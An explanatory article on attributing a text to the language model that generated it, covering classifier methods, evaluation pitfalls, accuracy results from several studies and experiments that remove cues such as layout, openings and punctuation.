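# Identifying which language model wrote a response from its text alone

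## What it means to identify the model behind a text

Model attribution is the task of identifying which language model, called the generator or source, wrote a text, using only the text itself. An investigator might use it to trace a harmful text to a provider, and a company might use it to check a suspicion that a competitor trained on its outputs. Attribution also matters for AI training, because developers train models on large collections of paired responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one, and the two responses often come from different generators. If the text reveals its generator, training on such pairs may reward a response's source as well as its quality.

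In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) print answers from two 2024 models, ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to a question about coping with loneliness. Both give much the same advice, including calling friends, volunteering, exercising, seeing a therapist and getting a pet, and both end with a sentence that begins with "Remember". Their layouts differ a good deal. ChatGPT's answer has eleven numbered items, each with a short title, a colon and one or two full sentences. Claude's has seven numbered headings with three to five bullets under each, and most bullets are only a few words long.

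Someone who had read a few dozen answers from each model could probably sort new ones by model fairly well. Any feature of a response that helps with this is a source cue. A single cue is weak evidence. When Sun and colleagues asked models whether polar bears could migrate to new habitats, Claude wrote one plain paragraph, while ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek all wrote numbered lists with short titles. A numbered list therefore makes some models more likely but doesn't identify which one wrote the response, so attribution has to combine many cues.

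### Neighbouring problems

Identifying which model wrote a text is a different problem from deciding whether a human or an AI wrote it. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, split the question "who wrote this?" into three: human or AI, which AI, and which human. A detector of AI text can use features that all generators share, but those features don't help tell one generator from another. Researchers have also, since 2020, treated as a separate problem whether two texts have the same source, which can be decided without naming that source.

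Watermarking is another way to identify the model behind a text. The provider plants a statistical mark in the text while the model generates it, and a matching detector looks for the mark afterwards. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) divides the field into methods that embed a marker beforehand and methods that infer the source from the finished output. A detected marker is explicit evidence, while inference yields only a probability but works on text from any model. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a watermark exists only if the provider chose to add one.

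An auditor with access to a live model can probe it by sending prompts chosen to bring out its peculiarities, repeating them as often as needed. The model's owner can also train a secret trigger into it, so that a certain input produces a telltale reply. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, contrast both methods with passive attribution, which works from ordinary outputs. Passive attribution is the relevant case for an existing dataset, because someone else chose the prompts and the models behind the responses may no longer be available.

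### Candidate lists, chance and confusion

Most research treats attribution as a closed-set problem, in which the answer must be one of a fixed list of candidate models. *A Survey of AI-generated Text Forensic Systems* (2024) defines the task as a function that takes a text and returns one of k labels, one for each known generator. In open-set attribution, the true generator may be a model that was not in the classifier's training data, so the system needs a way to return "none of these", for instance by abstaining when its confidence is low.

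To measure which models resemble each other, Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on responses from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Microsoft's Phi-4, then gave it responses from Grok. The classifier assigned 82.8% of the Grok responses to ChatGPT. This result is informative about similarity, but it is wrong as an attribution. The classifier could only choose among the five models it was trained on, so more training data from those models would not have made a correct answer possible.

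Some set-ups fall between the two. Ko and colleagues use one label for each model family, such as GPT or Claude, and test on versions that were absent from training. The correct label is then on the list even though the specific model is new. Desai and colleagues drop the list and prompt a general-purpose language model to name the developer and version.

An accuracy figure means little without the chance level, which is the accuracy of random guessing. With K models and equally many texts from each, chance is 1/K, or 50% for two models, 20% for five and 5% for twenty. If the texts are unevenly split, the baseline to beat is higher. For example, if one model wrote 60% of the texts, a classifier that always names that model scores 60%.

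A confusion matrix breaks accuracy down by generator. Each row holds the texts of one true source, each column the texts that received one label, and correct answers lie on the diagonal. Here is an invented case with 100 texts from each of three generators:

| True source | Labelled A | Labelled B | Labelled C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 70 | 28 |
| C | 2 | 26 | 72 |

Overall accuracy is 240 out of 300, or 80%, but the errors are uneven. The classifier almost never misses A but often confuses B with C, as one would expect if B and C were two versions of one model. The matrix also gives two measures for each class. Recall for B is the share of B's texts that were labelled B (70%), and precision is the share of texts labelled B that B wrote (70 of 97, or 72%). Many papers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged over the classes.

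### Why attribution is possible

Given a prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses, and each response is a draw from that distribution. Two models define different distributions for the same prompt, and attribution relies on the difference.

Suppose a fair coin picks generator A or generator B, and the winner responds to a prompt. Write P(y) for the probability that A produces response y, and Q(y) for the probability that B does. The best possible classifier knows both distributions and names whichever generator gives y the higher probability. Its accuracy is

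½ Σ max(P(y), Q(y)),

where the sum runs over all responses. Since max(a, b) = ½(a + b + |a − b|), and since P and Q each sum to 1, this equals

½ + ½ TV(P, Q), with TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|.

TV is the total variation distance. It is 0 when the distributions are identical, so the classifier's accuracy is 50%, and 1 when the generators have no possible response in common, so perfect accuracy is attainable.

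In a toy case, every response is a single word, either "Certainly" or "Sure". Generator A writes "Certainly" 70% of the time and B writes it 40% of the time. The total variation distance is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, so no classifier can beat 65%. Answering A on "Certainly" and B on "Sure" reaches this limit, because it is right on 70% of A's responses and 60% of B's. If each response instead has ten such words, drawn independently, answering A when six or more are "Certainly" gives 84% accuracy. With fifty words, the best accuracy is about 99%. Words in real text are not independent, so the exact figures do not carry over, but the toy case shows how small differences in habit can add up to near-certainty over a few paragraphs.

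The formula gives the highest accuracy achievable when both distributions are known, but real classifiers have only samples. If a generator always picks its most probable next word, it has exactly one response per prompt, and the distance between two such generators is 1 even if their responses differ only by a comma. A classifier that was not trained on that prompt cannot use the comma and must rely on regularities that recur across prompts. Measured accuracy therefore gives only a lower bound on the distance. If a classifier scores 99% on two balanced generators, their total variation distance is at least 0.98, up to sampling error. A score of 55% may mean that the generators are nearly alike or just that the classifier is poor.

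It also matters that both generators answer the same prompts. If A answered cooking questions and B answered legal ones, a classifier could score perfectly by recognizing the topic, without learning anything about either model.

The reasons the distributions differ are less obvious, since current models share the same basic architecture, the same training objective and much of their training text, as Sun and colleagues note. Differences in data probably explain part of the variation, but other differences in training also matter. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained models on exactly the same data and could still tell their outputs apart when the models differed only in size, optimization settings or even the random seed.

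### From news generators to chat models

Attribution of human authors is older than language models, and early work on machine text borrowed its methods. In 2020 Uchendu, Le and colleagues, in *Authorship Attribution for Neural Text Generation*, gave political news headlines to eight generators, including GPT-2, and added the journalists' own articles as a ninth source. A random forest (a vote among many decision trees) using psycholinguistic features reached an average F1 of 0.90, higher than every neural network they tried. A check using only topics and short word sequences scored 0.38, against about 0.11 for random guessing, so subject matter may have carried some of the signal. The follow-up benchmark by Uchendu, Ma and colleagues (2021), *TURINGBENCH*, had nineteen generators plus human writers. RoBERTa, a pretrained encoder (a neural network that turns text into a vector of numbers),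 did best there, with 81.7% against a chance level of 5%. Paid human raters had the easier job of telling machine text from human text and did barely better than chance. By 2024 the generators included chat models, and McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024), in *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, proposed treating each model as an author with its own style. Their classifier counted short runs of words, characters and parts of speech, and it separated ChatGPT, Claude and human writers with an average F1 of 0.91. Studies in 2025 turned to telling chat models from one another, and Sun and colleagues reached 97.1% on five of them.

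### Why the source could matter in training

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Developers use such pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a score r(x, y) meant to reflect quality. The usual recipe rests on a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It sets the probability that the chosen response c beats the rejected response d at σ(r(x, c) − r(x, d)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss,

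−log σ(r(x, c) − r(x, d)).

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so anything that adds the same amount to both, such as the difficulty of the prompt, cancels out. Source cues remain in the difference when different generators wrote the two responses. Suppose that generator A wrote the chosen response and generator B the rejected one in most pairs of a dataset. A score that simply rose with A's phrasing and layout would lower the loss on most of those pairs, regardless of the quality of each response. The loss therefore permits a reward model to favor A's style, but this does not show that trained reward models do so.

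Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It compares the model in training, π, with a frozen reference copy, π₀, and minimizes

−log σ( β log[π(c|x)/π₀(c|x)] − β log[π(d|x)/π₀(d|x)] ).

Here π(c|x) is the probability that the model gives to response c after prompt x, and the constant β sets how much weight departures from the reference copy get. The expression has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss, with β times the log-ratio in place of the score. A preference for A's style would raise the score in a reward model, but under DPO it would directly change how the language model writes, because the loss falls whenever A-like text becomes more probable relative to B-like text.

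## Training a classifier to name the source model

Training an attribution classifier requires texts with known sources, so researchers usually generate their own. They choose candidate models, send them all the same prompts, and label each response with the model that wrote it. They then train the classifier on most of the responses and test it on the rest. The training itself is routine, and misleading accuracy figures mostly come from how the researchers collect and divide the responses.

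### Collecting comparable responses

Sun and colleagues studied three groups of models. The chat group had five large models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2 (Grok-Beta in the paper's appendix). The instruct group had four smaller open models tuned to follow instructions: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The base group had the same four models without that tuning. Each model wrote 10,000 texts for training and 1,000 for validation. The chat and instruct models answered prompts from UltraChat, a dataset of dialogues and instructions. Base models continue a text rather than answer it, so their prompts came from FineWeb, a dataset of web text.

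All candidate models in a group should get the same prompts, because otherwise a classifier can use topic to tell them apart. Žatuchin (2026), in *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations*, reused 5,028 answers that earlier studies had collected from five deployed systems: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without web search, Grok, and Perplexity's sonar-pro. Those studies had not asked every system the same questions. Grok's answers were about gifts and company reputations, while Perplexity had answered no gift questions. The classifier scored 97.84% on unseen prompts from the mixture. But when the reputation answers were kept out of training, so that every Grok training example was about gifts, it assigned none of Grok's 120 reputation answers to Grok. The reputation answers had also been collected with web search on, so topic may not be the only cause.

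*The Topic Confusion Task* (2021) offers a more direct test for this problem, using two groups of human writers. In the training data, one group writes only about topic 1 and the other only about topic 2, and in the test data the groups swap topics. A classifier that relies on style should still identify the right writer, but one that relies on topic will tend to pick someone from the wrong group. The number of such errors therefore indicates how much the classifier depends on topic. The same swap would work with language models in place of human writers.

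Length also needs care, because it is a legitimate source cue if a model naturally writes short responses but an artefact if the researcher's settings shortened them. Part of Žatuchin's data came from a study that capped every answer at 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). With this cap, 83.1% of Gemini 3 Flash's answers stopped mid-sentence, against 2.2% for GPT-5.2 and 0.5% for Perplexity. A classifier could have recognized Gemini by a missing full stop, so Žatuchin cut every answer to its first 800 characters. Accuracy fell only from 98.14% to 97.84%, which shows that the broken endings had contributed little. Sun and colleagues used the first 512 tokens of each response, which probably had little effect on their accuracy, since it levelled off beyond 256 tokens.

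Discarding defective responses can reintroduce the topic problem. In Žatuchin's data, GPT-5.2 returned 136 empty answers on 43 of 250 prompts, mostly ones that called for long answers, and nearly half concerned health technology. Deleting only the empty answers leaves GPT-5.2 with a different mix of questions from the other models. Ko and colleagues avoided this in their benchmark, MAABench, by keeping a prompt only if all five of their models produced an acceptable response.

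Decoding settings, such as the temperature that controls how random the word choices are, should also be the same for all candidates where possible, though they seem to matter much less than the choice of model. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to tell apart responses that Llama 3.1 8B had produced with different sampling methods. The best accuracy for any pair of methods was 59.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. For five temperatures from 0 to 1, accuracy was 37.9%, compared with 20% for guessing. In their experiment on the chat group, they used each provider's default settings, so it identifies a model together with its defaults.

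### Keeping test prompts out of the training data

All responses to a given prompt should go into the same set, either training or test. If each model answers every prompt several times and the researcher splits the responses at random, near-copies of the same answer will end up in both sets. The classifier could then score well by memorizing, for example, which model recommended Camembert in response to a question about cheese, and its test accuracy would overstate how well it would do on new prompts. If each model answers each prompt only once, a random split can instead make the test accuracy too low. When model A's answer about cheese is in the training set and model B's is in the test set, the cheese vocabulary they share counts as evidence that A wrote B's answer.

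Different prompts can overlap in content. *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (2024) gives the example of a dataset with restaurants among its training topics and cooking among its test topics. Texts on these two topics share much of their vocabulary. A careful split therefore also keeps prompts that are close paraphrases of each other on the same side.

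Žatuchin used cross-validation, dividing the prompts into five parts and testing on each part in turn after training on the other four. Ko and colleagues split the data once, by the headline or title behind each prompt. Sun and colleagues held out 1,000 responses per model but do not say whether they split by prompt. Their classifiers did well on prompts from different datasets, so leakage is unlikely to explain much of their result.

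### Logistic regression on TF-IDF features

The simplest successful method represents a response by the words and pairs of adjacent words in it, and ignores their order otherwise. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) gives each of these features j the value

x_j = count_j × ln(N / n_j),

where count_j is how often the feature occurs in the response, N is the number of training responses and n_j is the number of them that contain the feature. A word that occurs in nearly every response gets a value close to zero. Standard software adds small corrections and rescales the values so that long responses don't get larger ones across the board.

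Logistic regression then learns a weight w for every combination of model and feature, plus a constant b for each model. The score of model k is

s_k = b_k + Σ w_kj x_j,

with the sum running over all features. The classifier converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, p_k = e^(s_k) / Σ e^(s_m), where the sum runs over all candidate models m, and names the model with the highest probability.

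Here is an invented example with three generators, 1,000 training responses and constants of zero. "Certainly" occurs in 50 of the training responses, "such as" in 400, "based on" in 100 and "the" in 990. A new response contains "certainly" once, "such as" twice, "based on" once and "the" four times.

| Feature | Count | ln(N/n) | TF-IDF value | Weight for A | Weight for B | Weight for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
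| certainly | 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| such as | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| based on | 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| the | 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 |

A's score is 3.0 × 0.6 + 1.8 × 0.4 − 2.3 × 0.4 + 0.04 × 0.2 = 1.61. The same calculation gives −0.68 for B and −0.93 for C. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 84.7%, 8.6% and 6.7%, so the classifier predicts A. "Based on" favored B, but "certainly" and "such as" outweighed it. A real classifier adds up thousands of such terms.

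Training starts with all the weights at zero, which gives each of the three generators a probability of one third, and adjusts them to reduce the average loss over the training responses. The loss for a response is −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the true source. For the response above, the loss is 0.17 if A wrote it and 2.45 if B did. Most implementations also penalize large weights, because otherwise the classifier could put a huge weight on a rare word that happened to occur in only one model's training responses.

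The method takes little compute, and anyone can inspect the result by sorting the weights. Sun and colleagues found "such as", "certainly" and "overall" near the top of the list for ChatGPT, and "here", "according to" and "based on" near the top for Claude. The main weakness is that the score is just a sum of weights, so "certainly" counts the same at the start of a response as in the middle, and no weight can represent a pattern that extends over a whole paragraph.

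Researchers train these classifiers on different features. Instead of words, Žatuchin used runs of two to four characters, which also capture punctuation and list markers. Others use raw word counts without down-weighting common words.

### Fine-tuning an encoder with an output layer

A pretrained encoder computes features from the text, and training can adapt them to the task, whereas word counts are features that someone chose in advance.

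Sun and colleagues used LLM2vec, a 2024 method that converts a language model into an encoder. The encoder takes up to 512 tokens and produces a vector for each one, and averaging these gives a single vector h for the response. A new output layer then computes one score per candidate, s_k = b_k + w_k · h, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This is logistic regression again, with h in place of the TF-IDF values. In Ko and colleagues' version, h has 3,584 numbers, so the layer needs only 17,920 weights and five constants for five candidates.

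Unlike the linear method, this one also trains the encoder. When the classifier gives the true source a low probability, backpropagation computes how each weight in the network contributed to the error, and the optimizer adjusts the encoder's weights as well as the output layer's. After enough examples, the encoder produces vectors that are far apart for different generators, even though its original training had nothing to do with authorship.

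Updating billions of weights takes a lot of computing resources, so Sun and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W and adds a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. They used a rank of 16, which means B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns then needs about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. They trained for three passes over the data in batches of eight responses, which comes to 18,750 updates for the five chat models.

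### What accuracy the methods reach

The fine-tuned LLM2vec classifier identified which of the five chat models wrote a response with 97.1% accuracy on 5,000 validation responses, compared with 20% for guessing. Sun and colleagues also tried older encoders. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Group | Guessing | TF-IDF and logistic regression | ELMo | BERT | T5 | GPT-2 | LLM2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
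| Chat (5 models) | 20 | 85.5 | 90.8 | 91.1 | 90.5 | 92.1 | 97.1 |
| Instruct (4 models) | 25 | 83.7 | 91.0 | 91.5 | 89.8 | 92.3 | 96.3 |
| Base (4 models) | 25 | not reported | 69.8 | 66.0 | 67.9 | 80.2 | 87.3 |

Although ELMo, BERT, T5 and GPT-2 date from 2018 to 2020, they all scored about 91% on the chat models. Sun and colleagues fully fine-tuned these encoders and tried eight learning rates, so careless tuning is unlikely to explain why they scored below LLM2vec. The linear method scored lower still, partly because its input contains only words. With punctuation and formatting removed, LLM2vec scored 95.1% on the chat models, about ten points above the linear method on comparable text.

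Sun and colleagues also trained a separate classifier for each pair of chat models:

| | Claude | Grok | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.3 | 97.7 | 98.7 | 97.2 |
| Claude | | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Grok | | | 99.4 | 98.7 |
| Gemini | | | | 99.9 |

Every pair is easy to separate, though the two hardest both include ChatGPT. In the instruct group, pairwise accuracy ranged from 96.1% (Qwen and Mistral) to 99.9% (Gemma and any other model).

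Among the base models, pairwise classifiers reached at least 95.7% accuracy on five of the six pairs, but only 81.7% on Llama and Qwen. If the four-way classifier confused Llama and Qwen as often as the pairwise one did, this pair would account for about 9 of its 12.7 percentage points of error, and so for most of the apparent difficulty of base models. The base models also received different prompts and decoding settings from the instruct models, so the difference between 96.3% for instruct models and 87.3% for base models doesn't measure the effect of instruction tuning alone.

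More training data improves accuracy up to a point. Sun and colleagues varied the number of training responses while keeping the number of updates fixed, so that larger datasets did not also mean longer training. On the instruct group, where chance is 25%, accuracy was 40.3% with ten responses and levelled off at about 10,000.

All of these models are now old, but newer ones are no harder to tell apart under the same conditions. In October 2026 Ko and colleagues applied Sun's method to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Small and Llama 3 70B. The classifier reached 99.6% accuracy on test texts of the same kind as the training texts, even though the prompts had ruled out headings, lists and opening remarks, which removed most of the obvious layout cues. But it was trained on about 30,000 texts per model, three times as many as in the original experiment, so the higher score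 does not show that models have become more distinct.

The method did worse on OpenTuringBench, a collection of news articles by seven open models, where Ko and colleagues got 89.9% with it. Three other ways of training the same encoder scored between 99.8% and 99.9% on the same articles, so the texts evidently contained enough information to identify their sources, and the method missed some of it.

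Linear classifiers have also done better since 2025. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, trained one on financial-risk texts from seven generators, including DeepSeek-V3.2, gpt-oss-120b and three Qwen models. Using words and word pairs as features, it scored 98.7%, where guessing would score about 14%. DistilRoBERTa, a small pretrained encoder that Armstrong fine-tuned for the same task, scored 96.0%. An earlier ten-way experiment on the same kind of text reached 98.15%. The narrow subject probably helped, because when all texts are about financial risk and come from similar prompts, vocabulary varies less with topic, and more of the remaining variation comes from the generator. UltraChat's prompts range much more widely, which may be why the linear method reached only 85.5% there. A linear classifier is therefore a reasonable first choice for auditing texts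 in one narrow domain, and it may be enough.

### Classifiers for models on Chatbot Arena

Two teams provide independent evidence using models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Their experimental designs differ from Sun's and from each other's.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, used 22 models and asked a yes-or-no question: did this particular model write the response? They trained a separate logistic regression for each combination of prompt and target model. Each one had 50 responses from the target and 50 from the other models, with 80% for training and 20% for testing, so guessing gives 50%. They averaged over 200 prompts of each type. For the seven models whose results on English prompts they list, accuracy was as follows:

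| Features | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | 63.2% | 77.7% |
| TF-IDF | 88.4% | 94.4% |
| Raw word counts | 92.0% | 95.8% |

Accuracy was even higher on specialized prompts, such as mathematics problems, and on prompts in languages such as Chinese. Raw counts beat TF-IDF for all seven models, possibly because TF-IDF gives less weight to very common words such as "the" and "and", which models use at different rates.

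These figures come from an easier task than Sun's. Training and test responses answered the same prompt, so the classifier could use the content of a model's habitual answer as well as its style. The figures are relevant to someone who can choose the prompt in advance, but they don't measure accuracy on new prompts. The balanced test sets also make the classifier look more reliable than it would be if the target wrote only a small share of the responses. Suppose it correctly classifies 95% of the target's responses and 95% of the other models' responses, and all 22 models are equally common. For every 0.95 correct identifications of the target, there are 21 × 0.05 = 1.05 false ones, so only about 48% of the responses it attributes to the target are correctly attributed.

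In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) built a single classifier for 25 models and tested it on unseen prompts. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on responses to up to 4,000 Reddit and Quora questions per model. They dropped responses shorter than 100 tokens and deleted the symbols for headings, bold text and lists, so that the classifier would depend less on formatting. With the full training set, the classifier named the right model for 79.2% of the test responses, compared with 4% for random guessing. The right model was among its top five guesses for 97.3% of the responses. Halving the training data lowered these figures only to 76.9% and 96.3%.

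The gap between 79.2% and 97.3% suggests that the classifier usually narrowed the choice to a few similar models and then sometimes picked the wrong one. That is likely, since the candidates include two sizes of Llama 2 chat model and two versions each of Zephyr and Starling, whereas Sun's five chat models came from five different companies.

Min and colleagues also tested their classifier on responses they collected through Chatbot Arena itself, from Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 2 9B. It identified the source of 167 of 180 responses to prompts from the training data and 161 of 180 responses to new prompts. The difference of six could easily be chance in samples this small. At least for these three models, the classifier did not depend on having seen the prompt in training.

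## Which features of a response give its source away

High accuracy doesn't show which cues a classifier used. Min and colleagues' classifier did well even without the symbols for headings, bold text and lists, so other cues must have been enough. To test one kind of information at a time, researchers remove or scramble it in every response, train a new classifier on the altered responses, and measure its accuracy on altered responses it hasn't seen. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) used this method to find out what distinguishes one image collection from another, and Sun and colleagues applied it to text.

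### What removing a cue can show

Measuring how many source cues remain in altered responses requires training a new classifier on them. A classifier that has only seen ordinary responses may do badly on altered ones because they look unfamiliar, even if they still contain plenty of cues. McGovern and colleagues tested a detector of AI text against a paraphrasing program called DIPPER, and the detector's F1 fell from 0.992 to 0.761. That drop matters to anyone who relies on the detector, but it doesn't measure how much information the paraphrases contained, because a classifier trained on paraphrases might have done better.

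Retraining a classifier on altered text gives a lower bound on the identifying information that remains. If the new classifier scores 90%, the altered text still contains enough information for 90% accuracy. A low score may just mean that the classifier is poor, as with unaltered text. Applying one rule to every response, such as deleting all punctuation, can't increase the total variation distance between two generators, because anyone who has the original responses could apply the rule too.

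A cue can be enough to identify a response's source even if the original classifier does not use it. Suppose that generator A always opens with "Certainly" and always uses headings, while B never does either. A classifier trained on only the openings or only the headings will score 100%. One trained on the full text could rely on either cue or both. Even if it relied entirely on headings, removing them and retraining would not lower accuracy, because the new classifier could use the openings. The drop in accuracy after retraining therefore does not measure how much the original classifier depended on the removed cue.

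Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, demonstrated this gap on a different task, deciding whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. A classifier given only the second sentence was right on 70% of a standard test set, because the people who wrote those sentences tended to word them differently for each label. A classifier given both sentences scored 91%. To test whether it also largely ignored the first sentence, Srikanth and Rudinger took examples that a partial or very simple classifier had got right and rewrote the first sentence so that the correct label changed. In one example, they moved a girl with an ox from a green field to the Sahara, which made it true that she was in a desert. The full classifier got 76% to 90% of the edited examples right for five of the six possible label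 changes, and 42% for the sixth, so it did use the first sentence. A follow-up with more tasks and datasets, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that some models do rely on the shortcut. Researchers can only tell whether a classifier relies on a cue by changing the cue and checking how the same classifier responds.

### Words, word order and layout

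Sun and colleagues altered the responses from all three model groups in seven ways. The table gives the retrained classifiers' accuracy in percent.

| What the classifier saw | Chat (5 models) | Instruct (4 models) | Base (4 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original response | 97.1 | 96.3 | 87.3 |
| Words without punctuation or formatting | 95.1 | 93.8 | 75.4 |
| The same words in random order | 88.9 | 88.9 | 68.3 |
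| Letters in random order | 39.1 | 38.6 | 38.9 |
| Markdown only | 73.1 | 77.7 | 38.5 |
| Paraphrase | 91.4 | 92.2 | 71.7 |
| Chinese translation | 91.8 | 92.7 | 74.0 |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1 | 57.5 | 44.7 |
| Guessing | 20 | 25 | 25 |

The classifier can get most of its accuracy from word choice alone. When the words in each response are shuffled, it can only use which words occur and how often, and it still identifies the source of 88.9% of the chat models' responses. Even the most common words help. Claude uses "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four chat models, which fits its habit of writing bullet points of a few words.

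Shuffling the words more than doubles the error rate, from 4.9% to 11.1%, so word order carries some information beyond the words themselves, although Sun and colleagues describe the loss as minimal.

Letter frequencies help little in identifying the model, because they are almost the same for all the models. Accuracy on shuffled letters is still 39.1%, nearly twice the chance level. Response length may explain part of this, since shuffling doesn't change the number of letters.

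Removing punctuation and formatting lowered accuracy by two points for the chat models and twelve for the base models. Base models rarely use markdown, the plain-text symbols that mark headings, bold text and lists, so their drop probably came mostly from the loss of punctuation and spacing.

To test layout, Sun and colleagues kept the markdown and replaced all other text with "xxx". One ChatGPT answer became twelve numbered items, each with a bold "xxx" followed by a plain one. The classifier identified the source of 73.1% of the chat models' responses from these skeletons. That figure doesn't come from formatting alone, because a skeleton also shows how many points a response makes. ChatGPT tends to put the title of each list item in bold, Claude often uses no bold text or headings, and Gemini uses more italics than the others. When Sun and colleagues had four different chat models compare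 ChatGPT's responses with Claude's, all four described ChatGPT's as more detailed and more heavily formatted.

Instructions about length and format only slightly reduced the accuracy of identification. When Sun and colleagues asked the instruct models for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.0%. When they asked for plain text without lists or markdown, it fell to 91.4%. Their examples suggest that accuracy stayed high because the responses still differed in length and layout. Asked for alternatives to Brie in a recipe, with the plain-text instruction added, ChatGPT named two cheeses in two sentences. Llama named six, each on its own line with a colon and a description, though it too used no markdown symbols.

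### Openings and stock phrases

Classifiers given only the first token of a response identified its source with about 50% accuracy, for both the chat and the instruct models. "Certainly" and "based on", which helped the linear classifier recognize ChatGPT and Claude, often appear in the first sentence, and ChatGPT also often begins with "Below is". Among the instruct models, "including" and "such as" are typical of Llama, and "let me" and "know if" are typical of Gemma, presumably from offers of further help. The base models have no such stock phrases. They are best identified by mostly ordinary words like "the" and "you", and their most common first words overlap heavily. This suggests that the characteristic openings come from the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

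Opening phrases are easy to delete, so their effect on accuracy is weak evidence of how well attribution would work on edited responses. A better test would remove the openings together with other obvious cues.

### Removing several cues at once

Modarres and colleagues ran such a test in October 2026 with one model from each of eight families: Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 32B, Mistral Small 3.2, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1. They described each response with four groups of features and trained a logistic regression on each group and on all four combined:

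- Behavioral features are 25 counts and ratios that cover length, sentences, paragraphs, headings, lists, punctuation and repetition.
- Stylometric features include vocabulary diversity, word length, the share of function words, and runs of up to three parts of speech.
- Lexical features are TF-IDF values for words, word pairs and runs of three to five characters.
- Semantic features are the 1,536 numbers that an OpenAI embedding model produces for the response. The embedding model is meant to capture meaning, but Modarres and colleagues note that it also captures style.

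They then removed cues in steps, first cutting up to 15 words from each end of the response, which deletes most stock openings and closings, then removing the formatting, and finally the punctuation, symbols and capital letters. Separately, they had GPT-4o mini paraphrase every response in full and applied all the removals to the paraphrases too. Accuracy is again in percent, and guessing would score 12.5%.

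| Version of the response | Behavioral | Stylometric | Lexical | Semantic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.4 | 60.7 | 80.1 | 66.0 | 81.4 |
| Ends cut off | 48.8 | 58.9 | 76.3 | 60.8 | 76.1 |
| Formatting also removed | 41.9 | 56.3 | 72.5 | 56.2 | 71.9 |
| Punctuation and capitals also removed | 25.6 | 49.6 | 67.8 | 50.9 | 67.0 |
| Full paraphrase | 48.1 | 53.3 | 68.2 | 57.8 | 71.9 |
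| Full paraphrase, then all removals | 23.1 | 41.8 | 53.9 | 41.9 | 55.9 |

The lexical features alone do almost as well as all four groups combined, and they are the strongest single group in every version. Cutting off the ends of the responses lowers the combined classifier's accuracy by only about five points. After paraphrasing and all the removals, the classifier still identifies 55.9% of the responses, more than four times the chance level.

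The accuracy on original responses, 81.4%, is well below the 97.1% that Sun and colleagues reached, but the task was harder and the method simpler. The classifier had eight candidates instead of five, and it was a logistic regression instead of a fine-tuned encoder. The 799 prompts left about 640 training responses per model, compared with 10,000 in Sun's study. Modarres and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 1, which makes word choices more varied than in Sun's instruct models, which always picked the most probable token. The difference from Sun's chat models may be smaller, because those ran at their providers' default settings. The lexical classifier's 80.1% is close to the 85.5% that Sun and colleagues got from a linear classifier with fewer candidates and over fifteen times as much data. The drops between the rows of the table are therefore more informative than the absolute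 figures.

Modarres and colleagues also varied how much text the classifier saw, using only responses of at least 400 words. After paraphrasing and all removals, accuracy was about 22% with 50 words from the beginning or middle, about 27% with 50 words from the end, and about 50% with the full text. The excerpts were all the same length, so the classifier could not use length as a cue. Openings are a convenient cue in untouched responses, but once the stock phrases are gone, the later part of a response is somewhat more revealing.

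### Does a paraphrase leave only the content?

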